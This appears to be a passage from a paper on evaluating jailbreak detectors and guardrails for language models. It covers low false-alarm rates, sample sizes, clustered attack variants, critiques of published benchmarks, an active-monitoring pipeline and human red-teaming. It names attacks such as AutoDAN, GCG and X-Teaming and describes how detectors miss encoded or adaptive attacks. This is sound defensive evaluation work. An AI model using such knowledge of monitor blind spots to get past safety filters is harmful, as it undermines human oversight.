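X gives most jailbreak outputs fairly high scores but has trouble separating them from the strangest harmless conversations. Y misses a fifth of the jailbreak outputs even at the lowest threshold shown, but it scores most of the rest higher than almost all harmless conversations.

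On a balanced test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, detectors X and Y each raise 10 false alarms, a rate of 1%. X correctly flags 920 of the harmful conversations and Y flags 800, so X is clearly more accurate, at 95.5% compared with 89.5%.

Suppose both detectors run on a service with a million conversations, of which 100 contain a jailbreak output, and staff can read about 200 alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so the detectors have to run at about 0.01%. At that rate, each gives about 100 false alarms, but X catches 10 jailbreak outputs and Y catches 60. With Y, staff find six times as many jailbreak outputs by reading 50 more alarms.

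Precision at three base rates shows where the reversal comes from:

| Base rate | X at 1% false alarms | Y at 1% | X at 0.01% false alarms | Y at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 45% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 8.4% | 7.4% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 9% | 38% |

Whatever the base rate, X is better at a false-alarm rate of 1% and Y is better at 0.01%. When harmful completions are rare, Y is the better choice only because the operator has to use a lower false-alarm rate. The balanced test could not have shown this, because its 1,000 harmless conversations would produce an average of only 0.1 false alarms at a rate of 0.01%.

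Piet and colleagues report a mild version of the same reversal. They trained a detector on one week of labelled prompts and compared leaving it unchanged with retraining it every week on its own predictions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the unchanged detector caught 98.0% of attempts and the retrained one 97.5%. At 0.3%, the retrained detector did better, catching 97.3% against 95.5%. They ran this comparison only once, so the half-point gap at 1% may be due to chance.

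### How many cases it takes

To tell two false-alarm rates $f_1$ and $f_2$ apart, an evaluator who tests each detector on a separate sample needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left[f_1(1-f_1)+f_2(1-f_2)\right]}{(f_1-f_2)^2}$$

harmless conversations per detector. The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of finding a real difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, this gives about 47,000 conversations per detector, in which one detector would raise about 24 false alarms and the other about 47. Rates ten times lower need ten times as many conversations. The 330 ordinary harmless prompts that Mariaccia and colleagues used are far too few for either comparison.

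Running both detectors on the same conversations reduces the number needed. If their false alarms are unrelated, 47,000 conversations are enough, instead of the 94,000 needed to test them on separate conversations. If the worse detector wrongly flags every conversation that the better one wrongly flags, about 16,000 are enough, because only the conversations on which they disagree help show which is better.

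Comparing detection rates takes far fewer cases. Telling a 70% rate from an 80% rate takes about 290 jailbreak outputs per detector, and telling 80% from 85% takes about 900. But at a base rate of 0.01%, finding 290 in ordinary traffic would mean searching about 2.9 million conversations, so the evaluator has to collect jailbreak outputs separately.

All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent, but harmless conversations from one user often resemble each other. If 47,000 conversations came from 5,000 users, and the detector's results on two conversations from the same user had a correlation of 0.2, the evaluator would need about 126,000 conversations for the same power.

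### Variants of one attack

Related attacks are a bigger problem, because researchers often produce hundreds of prompts from one jailbreak text. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the dataset from Piet and colleagues came from 76 texts, each combined with many harmful requests. If a detector recognises a text, it will probably catch most of the prompts that contain it. With $N$ prompts in clusters of size $m$, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision is roughly

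$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a detector's results on two prompts from the same cluster. With 3,000 prompts, clusters of about 39 and a correlation of 0.5, it is about 150. With a correlation of 1 it is 76. The true number is lower still, because the popular texts appear much more often than the rest.

Treating prompts built from the same jailbreak text as independent can make a detection rate look more precise than it is. Piet and colleagues built 1,600 prompts by combining each of 32 AutoDAN texts with 50 harmful requests. One detector caught about 10% of the prompts that produced harm. The 95% interval for that rate would be about 8% to 12% if those prompts were all independent, but about 2% to 25% if the detector caught or missed all 50 variants of each text as a group.

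An evaluator can get a realistic confidence interval by resampling whole clusters instead of single prompts. Deciding what counts as a cluster is harder. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the published prompts for one attack mostly repeated a single harmful request with different endings, so they built 850 prompts with distinct requests. Testing on these prompts shows whether a detector depends on the request, but all 850 still use the same technique.

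The evaluator also has to choose whether to average over prompts or over clusters of similar prompts. Suppose a test has 1,000 variants of one popular jailbreak and single examples of ten others. A detector that catches all the variants and two of the others has a detection rate of 99% by prompt and 27% by cluster. One that misses the popular jailbreak and catches eight of the others has rates of 0.8% and 73%, respectively. The average over prompts is the better guide to performance on this month's traffic if attackers use the popular jailbreak that often, but the average over clusters is probably a better guide to performance on attacks nobody has seen yet.

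### Four published comparisons

The four comparisons that include Prompt Guard differ on nearly every criterion:

| Comparison | What detectors judge | Positive cases | Harmless cases | Same false-alarm rate for all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues, April 2025 | Mainly prompts | 3,900 attempts | 19,650 real users' prompts | Yes, 1% for the main comparison and 0.1% for some |
| Wang and colleagues, June 2025 | Prompts, responses or internal signals | Nine kinds of attack | 805 ordinary, 1,000 borderline | No |
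| Mariaccia and colleagues, July 2025 | Prompts | 330 plain harmful requests, 4,165 disguised | 330 ordinary, 330 borderline | No, from 0% to 18.9% |
| Xin and colleagues, December 2025 | Prompts and responses | 417 harmful requests, plain and under ten attacks | 417 on matching topics | No, from 5% to 100% |

Piet and colleagues come closest to the design above. Their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, covers ten months of 2023, and they trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. An evaluation must also hold the date of the attacks fixed, because the detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months as new jailbreaks spread. Testing it on spring attacks and a rival on winter attacks would therefore favor it. Over the whole period, it caught 95.8% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Retraining it every week on its own predictions raised this to 99.7%, the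 same as retraining on true labels. Using its own predictions worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to label most new ones correctly.

The reported margin of error on the 99.7% is 0.06 points, but it comes from repeating the training with ten random seeds and leaves out the uncertainty from having so few distinct jailbreak texts. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. A rate of 0.1% on 19,650 harmless prompts is about 20 false alarms, so the true rate could be from about 0.06% to 0.16%.

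Mariaccia and colleagues rank detectors by the BELLS score, named after their benchmark. The detection rates for plain and disguised harmful requests each make up a quarter of the score, and the share of harmless prompts that raise no alarm makes up half. The score is therefore a form of balanced accuracy, and it is barely affected by the differences that matter when harm is rare. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% lowers the score by 0.0045, which a detector can offset by catching an additional 0.9% of the harmful prompts. Grok 2 ranks second with a score of 0.896, an average detection rate of 86.5%, and a false-alarm rate of 7.2%. DeepSeek V3 ranks fifth with a score of 0.839, an average detection rate of 68.5%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. In a million prompts with 100 harmful ones, Grok 2 would catch about 18 more harmful prompts than DeepSeek V3 and raise about 65,000 more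 false alarms.

The benchmark leaves borderline prompts out of the score, which avoids penalising detectors for debatable judgments. GPT-4, which scored highest, had an advantage over the other detectors because it produced the first round of labels. Human reviewers checked the harmful and borderline labels, and Mariaccia and colleagues kept a separate set for evaluating GPT-4, but they accept that some bias may remain.

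Wang and colleagues also combine several measures into one score, and a guardrail's score depends on which others are in the comparison. They rescale attack success, pass rate, delay, memory use and false alarms so that the worst guardrail gets 0 and the best gets 1 on each, then average the results. Prompt Guard ranks first, Llama Guard second when it judges responses, and one version of SelfDefend third. SmoothLLM has the worst attack success rate, so it sets the 0 on that measure. Removing SmoothLLM and rescaling the published figures drops Llama Guard to fourth.

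Their pass rate has a different fault, which is that it seems to count different things depending on whether a guardrail judges prompts or responses. For a guardrail that judges prompts, it counts every attack prompt that gets through, even if the model then refuses. For the versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner that judge responses, it always equals the attack success rate, which suggests that it counts only harmful responses that get through. Llama Guard's pass rate is 70% when it judges prompts and 23% when it judges responses, but its attack success rate is about 23% either way, barely below the model's 24% with no guardrail.

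Xin and colleagues test the whole pipeline, with one filter before the model and another after it, which is closer to how companies deploy detectors. They also match each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, which makes the false-alarm rates informative. But their main tables include attacks that the model refused, so a response filter scores lower when it correctly passes a refusal. For example, the DeepInception attack had a 0% success rate against Qwen2.5-7B. Four of the five response filters correctly flagged none of the responses, while the fifth, InjecGuard, flagged 73% and so appears to be the best. In a separate figure for one model, Xin and colleagues count only successful attacks, which is a fairer comparison.

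They conclude that filters stop most published attacks and that researchers should now focus on reducing false alarms. Some of the apparent success comes from filters that flag too much. Prompt Guard stops almost all attacks because it blocks almost everything, including harmless requests. Llama Guard does better, catching 96% of plain harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 6%. Even so, if one request in 10,000 were harmful and the harmless ones were as hard to classify as those in the test, only about one alarm in 600 would be correct.

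Newer tests put more emphasis on false alarms but still use fairly high false-alarm rates. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate for each kind of attack at a fixed low false-alarm rate, with false alarms measured on realistic traffic. Their strictest false-alarm rate is 1%, the same rate Shire and Kim use. That is far too high for a base rate of 0.01%. Companies can measure much lower rates on their own traffic, but outsiders can't run a rival detector on it. Public collections such as *WildChat*, with about a million conversations, are large enough to test detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, though they are several years old and some detectors may have been trained on them.

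### When the collected attacks are the wrong ones

The design lets an operator change the base rate afterwards, but it assumes that the jailbreak outputs in the test resemble those in use. If they differ only in the proportions of each kind of attack, an evaluator who knows the proportions in use can correct for this by reweighting the detection rates for each kind. Reweighting can't correct for a kind of attack that the test doesn't contain.

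Piet and colleagues built active monitoring for this situation. It works in four steps:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's response, and the process continues only if the response looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak text from the harmful request inside it.
3. The system combines the jailbreak text with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category of harm, and sends them to a small model.
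4. If the responses cover at least five categories of harm, the system raises an alarm.

Counting categories instead of harmful responses avoids false alarms on some long prompts that make the model ignore the new request and answer the original one again. All ten responses to such a prompt may be harmful, but they fall into the same category, so the system raises no alarm.

On the main dataset, active monitoring was clearly worse than the detector that retrained itself every week. On two automated attacks that the dataset doesn't contain, it was far better:

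| Attack | Active monitoring | Self-retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

These figures are shares of the prompts that produced harmful responses. If they carried over to live use, active monitoring would catch more jailbreak outputs overall once about 9% of them came from attacks like AutoDAN. The evaluator can't know that percentage in advance, because it depends on what attackers do next.

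### Fresh attacks by people

Human red-teaming, in which people try to get past a working system, deals with new attacks more directly than a fixed test set does. It measures the effort that skilled people need to find an attack the detector misses, whereas a fixed test set measures the share of known attacks that the detector catches.

A fixed test set and a red-teaming exercise can rank detectors in opposite orders. Suppose one detector catches 99% of the harmful outputs in a fixed set but misses everything written in a certain code, while another catches 90% and misses the rest at random. In the exercise, testers look for one method that gets answers to at least six of eight harmful questions. Against the first detector, a tester who discovers the code succeeds on all eight. Against the second, the chance of getting at least six answers past the detector with one try each is about 1 in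 43,000. A tester who can retry each question many times will still get past the second detector, so the result also depends on how many tries the exercise allows.

Red-teaming also doesn't test every detector on the same cases, which is the main advantage of a fixed set. Testers differ in skill, and they learn from one system what to try on the next. When Anthropic's testers found fewer vulnerabilities per attempt in its newer systems, some of the difference could have come from who was testing and for how long. A fairer comparison would assign testers to detectors at random, give each tester the same time and pay, and use the same model behind every detector. It would also count testers rather than attempts, since a thousand attempts by one person may be variations on one idea.

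Automated attacks that adapt to the guardrail result in each guardrail being tested on different prompts. Three of the nine attacks that Wang and colleagues used work this way, changing their prompts in response to what gets through. One of them, X-Teaming, spreads its attack over several turns and succeeded 91% of the time with no guardrail. GradientCuff reduced that rate to 64%, and every other guardrail left it at 85% or above.

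Evaluators often reuse attacks from a red-teaming exercise as the next fixed test set, which can be unfair to the detector the testers attacked. If they keep only the attacks that got past that detector, it will score close to 0% on them, while a detector nobody attacked may catch half. Evaluators can avoid this by collecting attacks against the model with no detector running, or by collecting the same number against each detector and reporting the results separately.
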